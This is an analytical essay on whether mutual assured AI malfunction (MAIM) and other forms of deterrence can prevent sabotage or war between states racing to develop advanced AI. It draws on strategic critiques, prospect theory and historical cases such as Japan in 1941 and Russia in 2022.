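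Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry it out. A cyberattack or sabotage might stay secret, and threats do little to deter an attacker who expects never to be identified. Attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage, which makes them less useful, but some require so few resources that a leader might try them even with a tiny chance of success.

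The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind in AI. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. If the leading state's AI sector is worth 90 and the lagging state's is worth 50, destroying both makes both states poorer but also removes the leading state's advantage of 40. A lagging state that cares mostly about relative power might welcome that. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten something the lagging state values more than its own AI sector, and the lagging state may doubt that its rival would escalate that far.

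A government can make a threat more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger it. But an opponent can then safely do anything just short of that trigger, and Mueller notes that leaders dislike commitments that limit their options. In the past decade, American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats.

### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on the vulnerability of AI projects, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A government that believed this would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected such sabotage, none would attempt to dominate the others through AI.

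Their paper contends that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write more cautiously that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. The cautious version is easier to defend. Large data centres are vulnerable now, but vulnerability deters a government only if it expects an attack and changes its plans as a result. Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way, and that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual.

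Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project by putting the data centre underground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe:

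1. Espionage against an AI developer's staff, communications and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage that makes an AI project go badly without revealing that anyone attacked it.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same kinds of target.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

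Hendrycks and his co-authors think states must work to keep MAIM stable. Governments would have to explain the escalation ladder to each other so that none mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. To protect a site's secrets, inspectors might use AI systems that report only whether it is following the rules. States would also keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless regimes and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The standoff is meant to last only until states can agree on a safer way to develop more capable AI.

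### How MAIM differs from MAD

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence effective. The table lists the main differences.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dominance through AI |
| How a state detects it | Satellites and radars see missiles in flight | Spies and satellites provide partial clues |
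| When the state responds | After the rival attacks, or once its missiles are on the way | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation, within an hour | A delay of uncertain length |

A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but AI capabilities grow in many small steps. A state could add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to respond. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It finds that MAIM in its current form falls short of the paper's conditions for deterrence.

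Even a clear red line would be of little use if a government could not tell when a rival had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that the United States and China are both prone to fail at observing each other's most advanced AI work. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a dangerous project, and that an intelligence agency would detect such a project 80 percent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists would be only about 30 percent, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

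The effects of sabotage are also uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its work elsewhere, and that AI development may come to depend less on a few large sites. But a year's delay could matter a great deal if it gave the lagging state time to catch up.

A state that attacks nobody has little reason to fear deliberate nuclear retaliation under MAD, but under MAIM it could be attacked for doing research on its own territory. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first.

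### The RAND objections and the reply

Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman published a critique of MAIM in March 2025. They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They wrote that if each side watched the other for a moment of danger that neither could identify, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

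The weaker of these objections is that there are too many targets. The most advanced AI work takes place in a few very large data centres, so an attacker would not need to destroy a country's whole AI sector to slow it down.

A more serious objection is that MAIM might not deter anyone even if the threat were believable. The RAND researchers point out that a state that stops its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project would be worth 100 if it succeeded, would cost another 5 to finish and has a 90 percent chance of being sabotaged. Stopping is worth zero, while continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so the state continues. To deter it, sabotage would have to do more than about 5.6 in harm on top of ending the project. Destroying an expensive data centre might do that, but the kinds of sabotage least likely to start a war, such as quietly spoiling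 the work inside one, probably wouldn't.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that MAIM would make their behaviour more predictable. They also think MAIM would help even if a rival refused to stop its AI project. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings.

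This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a less convincing defence of the threats themselves. A government that had publicly threatened sabotage might feel obliged to carry it out to protect its reputation, even if it would otherwise have waited. Hardening a data centre is also poor evidence of hostile intent, because a state that only wanted to protect its companies would do the same.

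Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a state can easily stay clear of that line by not attacking the American power grid. Both rivals do AI research every day and neither intends to stop, so if the line for AI is vague, neither knows how much research it can do without provoking an attack.

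Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that most projections put it at months to years and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster. Earlier red lines would leave more time to act, but they would also prohibit more ordinary research, so states would be less willing to accept them.

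Wildeford and Delaney also objected that attacks involving AI may be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because states would attack to stop a project rather than to punish an earlier attack. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it can't tell which rival is responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use mild sabotage to communicate growing alarm. Anonymous attacks are poorly suited to this, because the victim may not know who is alarmed or what would satisfy them, and will miss the message entirely if it mistakes the damage for an ordinary technical fault.

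Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports their view that a strong state may use force against a technology it fears. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Years of sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, also failed to end its nuclear programme, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A similar escalation from sabotage to bombing would be far more dangerous between two nuclear powers.

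### How likely is MAIM to work?

Oscar Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument in an article for IAPS. He assumes that the United States is ahead and breaks the case for MAIM into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this a 70 percent chance.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this a 60 percent chance.
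3. If both of those are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this a 60 percent chance as well.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows American AI development. On the same estimates, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168, or about 17 percent. Delaney doesn't calculate this second figure, but it matters more for the risk of war. Not every such confrontation would lead to war between the two countries, but a war would be most likely to start from one.

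Delaney describes the three claims as "largely independent", but he also says that the second and third estimates are conditional on the claims before them. If so, he can multiply the three estimates without assuming independence. However, he may not have fully adjusted the third estimate for what a Chinese attack would reveal. He acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the attacks that do happen should be concentrated in cases where the United States is more likely to back down.

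For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if attacked. China can partly tell whether it would, so China attacks 80 percent of the time if the United States would back down and 30 percent of the time if it would not. The overall chance of an attack is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 percent, but the United States now backs down after 80 percent of attacks instead of 60 percent.

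| Outcome | China can't judge American resolve | China can partly judge it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack that causes a six-month delay | 58% | 58% |
| Attack, and the United States backs down | 25% | 34% |
| Attack, and the United States does not back down | 17% | 8% |

Better knowledge of American resolve halves the chance of a confrontation in this example. That supports the case for regular talks between the two governments, although each would have a reason to exaggerate its resolve.

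The 25 percent estimate also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If American leaders feared sabotage so much that they never began an all-out race, MAIM would have worked without any attack. Delaney's conclusion allows for threats that succeed by themselves, but the estimate excludes them because his second claim requires attacks that cause a delay.

### From sabotage to war

A limited attack could lead to a war that neither government wanted at the start. Suppose Chinese intelligence wrongly concludes that an American company has begun an intelligence recursion, and China covertly damages the company's data centre. American investigators trace the damage to China but can't tell whether it was a single warning or the first part of a larger attack.

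A Chinese attack on an American data centre could look much more aggressive than China intended, because the data centre may also serve banks, hospitals or the armed forces. The president, under pressure not to appear weak, might then order a strike on a Chinese data centre. Chinese leaders might think the Americans were using the incident as an excuse to cripple China's AI industry, and respond with missiles. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might fear nuclear escalation well before it happened.

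People would choose each of these steps, so none would be an accident in Mueller's sense. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the victim responds to sabotage with a physical attack, a 20 percent chance that the saboteur then responds with missiles, and a 20 percent chance that the fighting then becomes nuclear. The chance of all three is 0.8 percent, just above the 0.7 percent at which sabotage stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. A leader who considered only the victim's immediate response might put the nuclear risk at 0.1 percent and go ahead with the sabotage.

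MAIM could also involve repeated attacks, because sabotage often only delays a project. If each operation carried a 0.8 percent nuclear risk, ten would carry a combined risk of about 8 percent. These numbers may well be too high, since governments have usually limited their responses to cyberattacks. But past cyberattacks rarely threatened something a government considered essential to its survival. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem much less extreme.

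### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent limited attacks on AI projects by how they affect the attacker's decision. A state can protect its projects, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate, which increases the harm the attacker expects to suffer. It can also offer reassurance and rewards, which make peace more attractive.

Protection includes hiding important sites, defending them and keeping spare capacity so that no single loss is crippling. It works whether or not the state can identify an attacker. But the state has to pay for most of it in advance, tight security slows research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller's version also includes striking a rival's offensive capabilities first, which could start the war the state is trying to prevent.

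Threats of retaliation may cost less, especially for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. They work best against large attacks that the attacker can't hide. For smaller attacks, Mueller considers better attribution clearly desirable. It makes retaliation more believable without threatening anyone who isn't planning an attack.

Reassurance might include joint AI projects between American and Chinese companies, or enough openness to calm fears of domination. Mueller considers reassurance more promising with other countries than with China, at least for now. Rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves.

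These approaches can interfere with one another. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious, but it also makes the rival more capable. A state also can't make its data centres as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure others. Whether to protect AI projects is the main practical disagreement between MAIM's supporters and the RAND researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues want the projects to remain vulnerable so that no state can race ahead unchecked, while Mueller and Mazarr want them to become more resilient so that attacking them isn't worthwhile.

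The "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026 takes the second view. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to keep progressing through an attack, and would not try to slow AI development.

In the earlier example, resilience could make sabotage not worth attempting. If resilience cut the chance of successful sabotage from 20 percent to 5 percent, the expected loss averted would fall from 12 to 3, below the expected loss of 6 from the attack itself. A rival could see spare data centres as purely defensive, because they can't be used to invade another country.

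It could also lose its last way of stopping an American superintelligence short of a large attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The leader in the example expects a loss of 60, far below the 183 at which a large attack would become worthwhile. Russia might be closer to that point than China, because it has less chance of catching up.

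## Leaders who attack despite trade and expected retaliation

The leaders in the examples so far compare war with peace and choose whichever they expect to be better. Real leaders may take a gamble with bad odds to avoid a certain loss, or convince themselves that a war they want will go well. They may also care more about staying in power than about their country.

In 1941, American officials relied on the standard argument against war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) quotes Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, who thought no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Japan attacked anyway, and the result was the disaster Acheson expected. *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) cites historical studies showing that governments often don't behave like a generic rational actor, and concludes that a threat has to fit the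 particular leaders it is meant to deter.

### Prospect theory

In the inequality, a leader multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose between gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but each additional unit of loss hurts less than the last. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

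In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured these effects with 25 graduate students, who chose between sure amounts of money and gambles for up to $400. The median student treated a 95 percent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $84, which is less than the expected loss of $95, and a 5 percent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, which is more than the expected loss of $5.

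With the median values from the experiment, a loss of size $x$ counts as $2.25 \times x^{0.88}$, and a chance $p$ of a loss gets the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}$$

Suppose a leader can either accept a sure loss of 80 or take a gamble with an 85 percent chance of losing 100 and a 15 percent chance of losing nothing.

1. The gamble has an expected loss of 85, so a leader who went by expected values would accept the sure loss.
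2. Raised to the power 0.88, the sure loss counts as 47.3 and the loss of 100 counts as 57.5. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both, so it doesn't affect the choice.
3. The 85 percent chance gets a weight of only 0.717, so the gamble counts as 0.717 × 57.5 = 41.2.
4. Since 41 is less than 47, the leader gambles.

This leader would take the gamble as long as the chance of the larger loss was below about 93 percent, whereas a leader who went by expected values would stop at 80 percent. A government that sees peace as a certain loss might therefore start a war it will probably lose, even if it understands the odds.

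The reference point is the hardest part of prospect theory to apply to governments. A Chinese leader who regards Taiwan as Chinese territory may count its permanent separation as a loss, while one who starts from the current situation would count unification as a gain. The theory predicts that the first leader would take greater risks. Researchers can rarely establish a leader's reference point before the decision, and if they infer it from the decision, they cannot use the theory to explain that decision.

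The students also knew the chances in each gamble, whereas leaders considering war do not, and the students had only modest sums at stake. Higher stakes may not remove the bias, though. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which students in Beijing could earn about three months' income in a session and still greatly overvalued small chances of winning. Those experiments involved gains, so they are only indirect evidence about leaders facing losses.

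### Small chances of disaster

The same theory gives a reason for leaders to fear nuclear retaliation more than the inequality implies. Suppose a leader could avoid a sure loss by attacking, but would risk retaliation that does 1,000 units of damage. Assume that the attack always prevents the loss and has no other downside. The table shows how large the sure loss would have to be before the leader attacked.

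| Chance of retaliation | Leader who goes by expected values | Leader who follows prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 83 |
| 10% | 100 | 134 |
| 50% | 500 | 408 |
| 90% | 900 | 748 |

When the chance of retaliation is 5 percent, a leader facing a sure loss of 60 would attack based on expected values but not under prospect theory, because the leader overweights the small chance of retaliation. At 50 percent the effect reverses, because the leader underweights the chance of retaliation and is willing to gamble on escaping it. A higher chance of retaliation still deters more in both columns, but for a leader who is already losing, it deters less than an expected-value calculation would suggest.

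These results are least reliable for the very small risks that matter most in sabotage. Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits their data reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, but they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. A leader told that a covert attack carries a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war might react as if the risk were 0.8 percent, the weight the formula gives, or as if it were zero. In the previous section's example, sabotage was worthwhile only if the risk was below 0.7 percent, so this difference could decide whether the leader attacks.

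### Believing what the plan requires

In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), the political scientists Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders' needs can distort their estimates. Some misperceptions are ordinary mistakes, such as judging a rival's intentions by the last crisis, but others arise because a leader who finds the current situation intolerable needs force to work and plays down warnings that it won't. HCSS's *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021) similarly allows that leaders may convince themselves they will succeed even when a more objective analysis predicts defeat.

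The terms of the inequality may therefore not be independent. In the original example, war was worth −50. If the value of peace fell from 50 to −20, the leader should still not attack. But suppose the leader also came to believe that the chance of retaliation was 5 percent instead of 10, because admitting the higher figure would leave no way out. War would then seem worth 60 − 10 − 50 = 0, more than peace, and the leader would attack. So making a rival desperate can weaken deterrence even if the rival's actual prospects in war stay the same.

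Lebow and Stein concluded that threats can backfire against leaders who already feel pressured to use force, because threats add to that pressure. In 1989 Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that such case studies mostly examine failures. When deterrence works, a leader may never seriously consider attacking and may leave no records for historians to study. Their objection is a good reason not to use famous wars to estimate how often deterrence fails, but it does not show that leaders in those wars judged the evidence fairly.

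### War to stay in office

A leader may benefit from a war that harms the country. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses this as a problem between citizens and a chief executive who knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. Citizens can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them. But the threat of removal gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting, because a further defeat would do little more harm to the leader's position and a late victory might save it.

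Suppose that if a president ends a failing war now, the country loses 20 units of value and the president is certain to lose the next election. Fighting on has a 20 percent chance of a victory that gains the country 40 units and an 80 percent chance of a defeat that loses it 60. The country's expected loss from fighting on is 40 units, twice the loss from stopping, but the president gets a 20 percent chance of staying in office instead of none.

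HCSS suggests that leaders worried about losing power soon might start a popular war just to stay in office longer. In a 2011 study, Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders at risk of a coup or revolt were more likely to start conflicts, while those at risk of losing office by ordinary means were less likely to.

Gambling for resurrection is easiest to imagine in a conventional war or a limited attack. Nuclear war would be a very bad gamble for a president who can go home after losing an election. A dictator who expects to die in a coup has less to lose, as in the earlier example of a threatened regime.

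### Germany in 1914

In 1914, Germany went to war with Britain, its largest export market, and Russia, another major trading partner. German leaders knew that war would interrupt this trade, but they hoped to limit the damage. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, changed the plan for invading France so that the army would bypass the Netherlands and Germany could keep importing supplies through it. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hoped for much of July that Britain would stay neutral.

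It is not entirely clear what German leaders expected from the fighting in 1914. Many people expected a short war, and the German plan depended on beating France within weeks. But Moltke had warned years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting, and at the end of July he wrote that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades. Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Russia would back down and let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, but in private he called the policy a leap in the dark.

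In 1914, German leaders were more pessimistic about continued peace than about war. Russia was expanding its army and railways, and German officers expected it to finish the main expansion programme by 1917. That spring, Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. The government also feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable great-power ally.

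Historians still dispute how far Germany wanted a general war in 1914 and how far it merely risked one. Either way, its leaders chose to put trade at risk rather than accept a diplomatic defeat. Their fear of Russia's future strength resembles the motive for a preventive attack in the race for AI, but it depended on a forecast that was far from certain. Russia's population and industry were growing quickly, yet its government had nearly fallen to a revolution in 1905.

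### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the clearest case of leaders attacking a rival they knew was much stronger. American industrial capacity was about ten times Japan's. Record attributes the decision mainly to Japanese pride and the threat that American sanctions would destroy Japan's economy.

Japan invaded China in 1937 and could not finish the war there. Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of its supply came from the United States. The United States began restricting exports of aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and other materials in 1940. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets.

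Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil shipments at once. He compared the licensing system to a noose around Japan's neck that he could jerk now and then, and he thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oilfields. But Acheson and other officials who controlled the permits refused every Japanese request. Roosevelt found out after returning from a meeting with Winston Churchill in August, and let the embargo stand. Together with British and Dutch measures, the embargo cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

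After the cut-off, Japan had little trade with the United States left to lose by fighting, a situation that is dangerous according to Copeland's trade-expectations theory. Japan could regain the trade only by meeting American terms, which were to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared they would have to give up Manchuria next, and perhaps even Korea and Formosa.

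They also had a deadline. Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less if it fought a major campaign. Its position at sea would soon get worse as well, because the United States had begun an enormous naval building programme. Japanese planners projected their fleet's tonnage as a share of the American total:

| Year | Japanese tonnage relative to American |
|---|---|
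| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

A small group of ministers and officers made the decision. They met 56 times between April and December in Liaison Conferences, and sent major decisions to the emperor for formal approval. On 6 September, Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told a conference in the emperor's presence that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even with strict controls on civilians. Two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said he feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

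Japan's planners did not expect to conquer the United States. A paper for the September conference predicted a long war and called an American surrender "well-nigh impossible". The planners intended to seize Southeast Asia, live off its resources and fortify the Pacific islands. They thought American opinion might turn against the war if Britain surrendered to Germany or if losses in retaking the islands grew too high, and that the Americans would then accept a settlement that left Japan most of its empire.

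Japan's leaders heard few encouraging estimates of their chances. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, said he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In August, young officials and officers at a government research institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. On 5 September, the emperor asked Hajime Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, whether Japan would definitely win. Sugiyama answered that he could not say so, only that there was a prospect of victory.

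Leaders who doubted the plan still struggled to name a better one. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the September conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight. But at the end of November Mitsumasa Yonai, a former prime minister, warned his colleagues against risking sudden ruin to avoid gradual decline. The choice he described closely resembles the one in the prospect theory example, between a sure loss of 80 and a likely loss of 100. Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte applied the theory to the case in 1997 and attributed the decision largely to fear of loss.

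But other explanations fit the same evidence. If Nagano thought submission would ruin Japan as completely as defeat, he could have chosen war for even a small chance of success, without any bias in weighing the odds. Record also finds plenty of wishful thinking. Many leaders believed that Japanese spirit could make up for America's industrial advantage, and that Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure a long war. Attacking Pearl Harbor made Americans much less likely to give up, because it united them.

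The way Japan's government worked also made the move to war hard to stop. Six of the eight main members of the Liaison Conferences were serving officers. The army had 11 of its 51 divisions available for Southeast Asia, no plan for a war with the United States and no proper assessment of American strength. It regarded such a war as the navy's business and was willing to go ahead unless the navy said outright that it would lose, which the navy never did. The historian Eri Hotta, whose book on the decision Kingston reviews in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, thinks this complicated system ensured that nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

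Japanese leaders at the conferences may also have missed the less dangerous option of attacking only the British and Dutch colonies. The navy assumed that the United States would fight anyway, but Record notes that the leaders seem not to have appreciated how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to persuade Congress to declare war over European colonies. The option deserved more attention than it got, although an untouched American base in the Philippines would have threatened Japan's supply lines.

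American controls on AI chips, sometimes compared to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, put China under less time pressure than Japan faced. Without oil, Japanese ships and aircraft would have stopped moving within about two years, and their commanders knew roughly when. A chip embargo works much more slowly, and China can still import most of the other goods it needs, so its leaders face no similar deadline to act. A wider embargo on energy or food would put China in a position much closer to Japan's in 1941.

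### Egypt in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked Israel even though the Egyptian government suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. Israel probably had a small nuclear arsenal by then, though it has never acknowledged one. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had taken in 1967, while Syria attacked in the north.

Egypt had no trade with Israel to lose. The occupation was already costing it revenue because the Suez Canal, once a major source of foreign currency, had been shut since 1967. President Anwar Sadat told his advisers shortly before the war that the economy was close to collapse. He had repeatedly threatened to fight and then put it off, which damaged his standing at home. Diplomacy had produced no Israeli withdrawal, and he saw little chance that waiting would help.

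Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting to defeat it. His army planned to seize a strip of land on the east bank of the Suez Canal, stay within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles and show that Israel could not hold the Sinai without unacceptable losses. Sadat expected this to force the superpowers to take the dispute seriously. Egyptian planners feared losing thousands of men in the crossing alone, but only about 200 died.

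Israeli intelligence wrongly assumed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and expected Sadat to wait for aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Its analysts judged the military balance reasonably well, but they did not see that a limited war could serve Sadat's purpose even if Egypt lost on the battlefield. Israeli forces later crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army, but Egypt recovered the whole Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty.

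Israel's nuclear weapons may have kept the Egyptian plan small, since an army near the canal did not threaten Israel's existence. But the range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles would have limited the plan anyway. On 14 October Egypt sent tanks beyond the missiles' cover to relieve pressure on Syria, and lost around 250 of them. This suggests that commanders were thinking mostly about air power. Either way, the nuclear threat did not stop a state from fighting for territory that its rival could lose and still survive. Sadat kept $r$ in the inequality low by limiting his aims.

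### Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 even though the European Union accounted for more than a third of its trade in goods and Western governments had warned for months that they would impose severe sanctions. President Vladimir Putin had prepared for some of the costs. Russia held about $630 billion in reserves and had reduced its use of the dollar, and Europe depended on Russian gas. He apparently did not expect Western governments to freeze around $300 billion of the reserves within days.

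Putin's forces prepared for a short campaign in Ukraine, but they were still fighting three years later. They had tried to reach Kyiv immediately, and some units had brought parade uniforms. Fewer than 200,000 troops attacked a country of about 40 million people, which makes sense only if Russian planners expected the government to collapse and most people to accept the result.

Putin's view of peace is harder to establish. He said that Ukraine was turning into a Western military base on Russia's border, and in 2021 he published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. His claim about the base suggests a preventive war against a growing threat, while the essay suggests an ambition that no settlement acceptable to Ukraine could satisfy. Domestic politics may have encouraged him, since his popularity had risen sharply after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but he faced no obvious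 threat to his position in early 2022.

Motivated misperception seems to better explain the size of Putin's error. He relied on a few close advisers, and the security services had reasons to tell him that Ukrainians would not resist. Three days before the invasion, he had senior officials state their support for his policy one by one on television, where few people would question the plan.

Economic interdependence and mutually assured destruction worked differently as restraints in the Ukraine war. The threat to Russian trade did not prevent the invasion. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and President Biden had ruled out sending American troops, so Putin could expect to avoid a war with the United States. Russia and the United States continued to avoid one even as Western weapons killed large numbers of Russian soldiers.

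### Preventive attacks that leaders rejected

Leaders have also considered preventive war and decided against it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured attacking first. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration quickly disowned his speech.

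American planners doubted that an attack would work. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 policy review, rejected preventive war partly for the same reason, and also because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. NSC-68 described the Soviet threat in extremely dark terms but argued that the United States could contain it by rearming.

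President Kennedy worried greatly about a Chinese nuclear bomb. In July 1963 he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a few Chinese weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which might delay the programme by only a few years. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb the next month.

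In 1969 the Soviet Union had better grounds to see China as an enemy. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River in March, and more fighting followed. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans made clear that they opposed an attack. Soviet leaders may have been seriously considering one, or they may have spread the idea to frighten China into negotiating. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to evacuate Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, but by then the two governments had begun to talk.

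These leaders held back for several reasons, including the risk of a long conventional war and doubts about whether an attack would end the rival's programme. They also thought they could tolerate the programme's success, because their own weapons would still deter the rival. A state would find a rival's success in AI harder to tolerate if it expected that AI to neutralise its nuclear forces. The leaders' decisions not to attack are therefore better evidence of how states respond to a rival that is catching up than of how they would respond to one that is about to dominate them.

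### Were the attackers irrational?

Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 was rational in the usual sense that its leaders consistently chose the option that best served their goals. Jeffrey Record quotes his description of "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Japanese leaders took American power into account, compared a probable defeat with the loss of their empire, and chose to fight while they still had fuel.

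In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most of the important decisions they examine were rational, including those of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. They call a decision rational, whatever its result, if leaders base it on a credible theory of how the world works and reach it through serious deliberation. They count Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as rational because they think Putin was following a credible theory about the balance of power. They count the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as irrational.

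A decision should not be judged by its outcome. Record makes a similar point about Churchill, who fought on in 1940 when Britain's only real hope was that the Soviet Union and the United States would enter the war. Germany and Japan then brought both countries in. Otherwise, historians might regard his decision as a heroic mistake.

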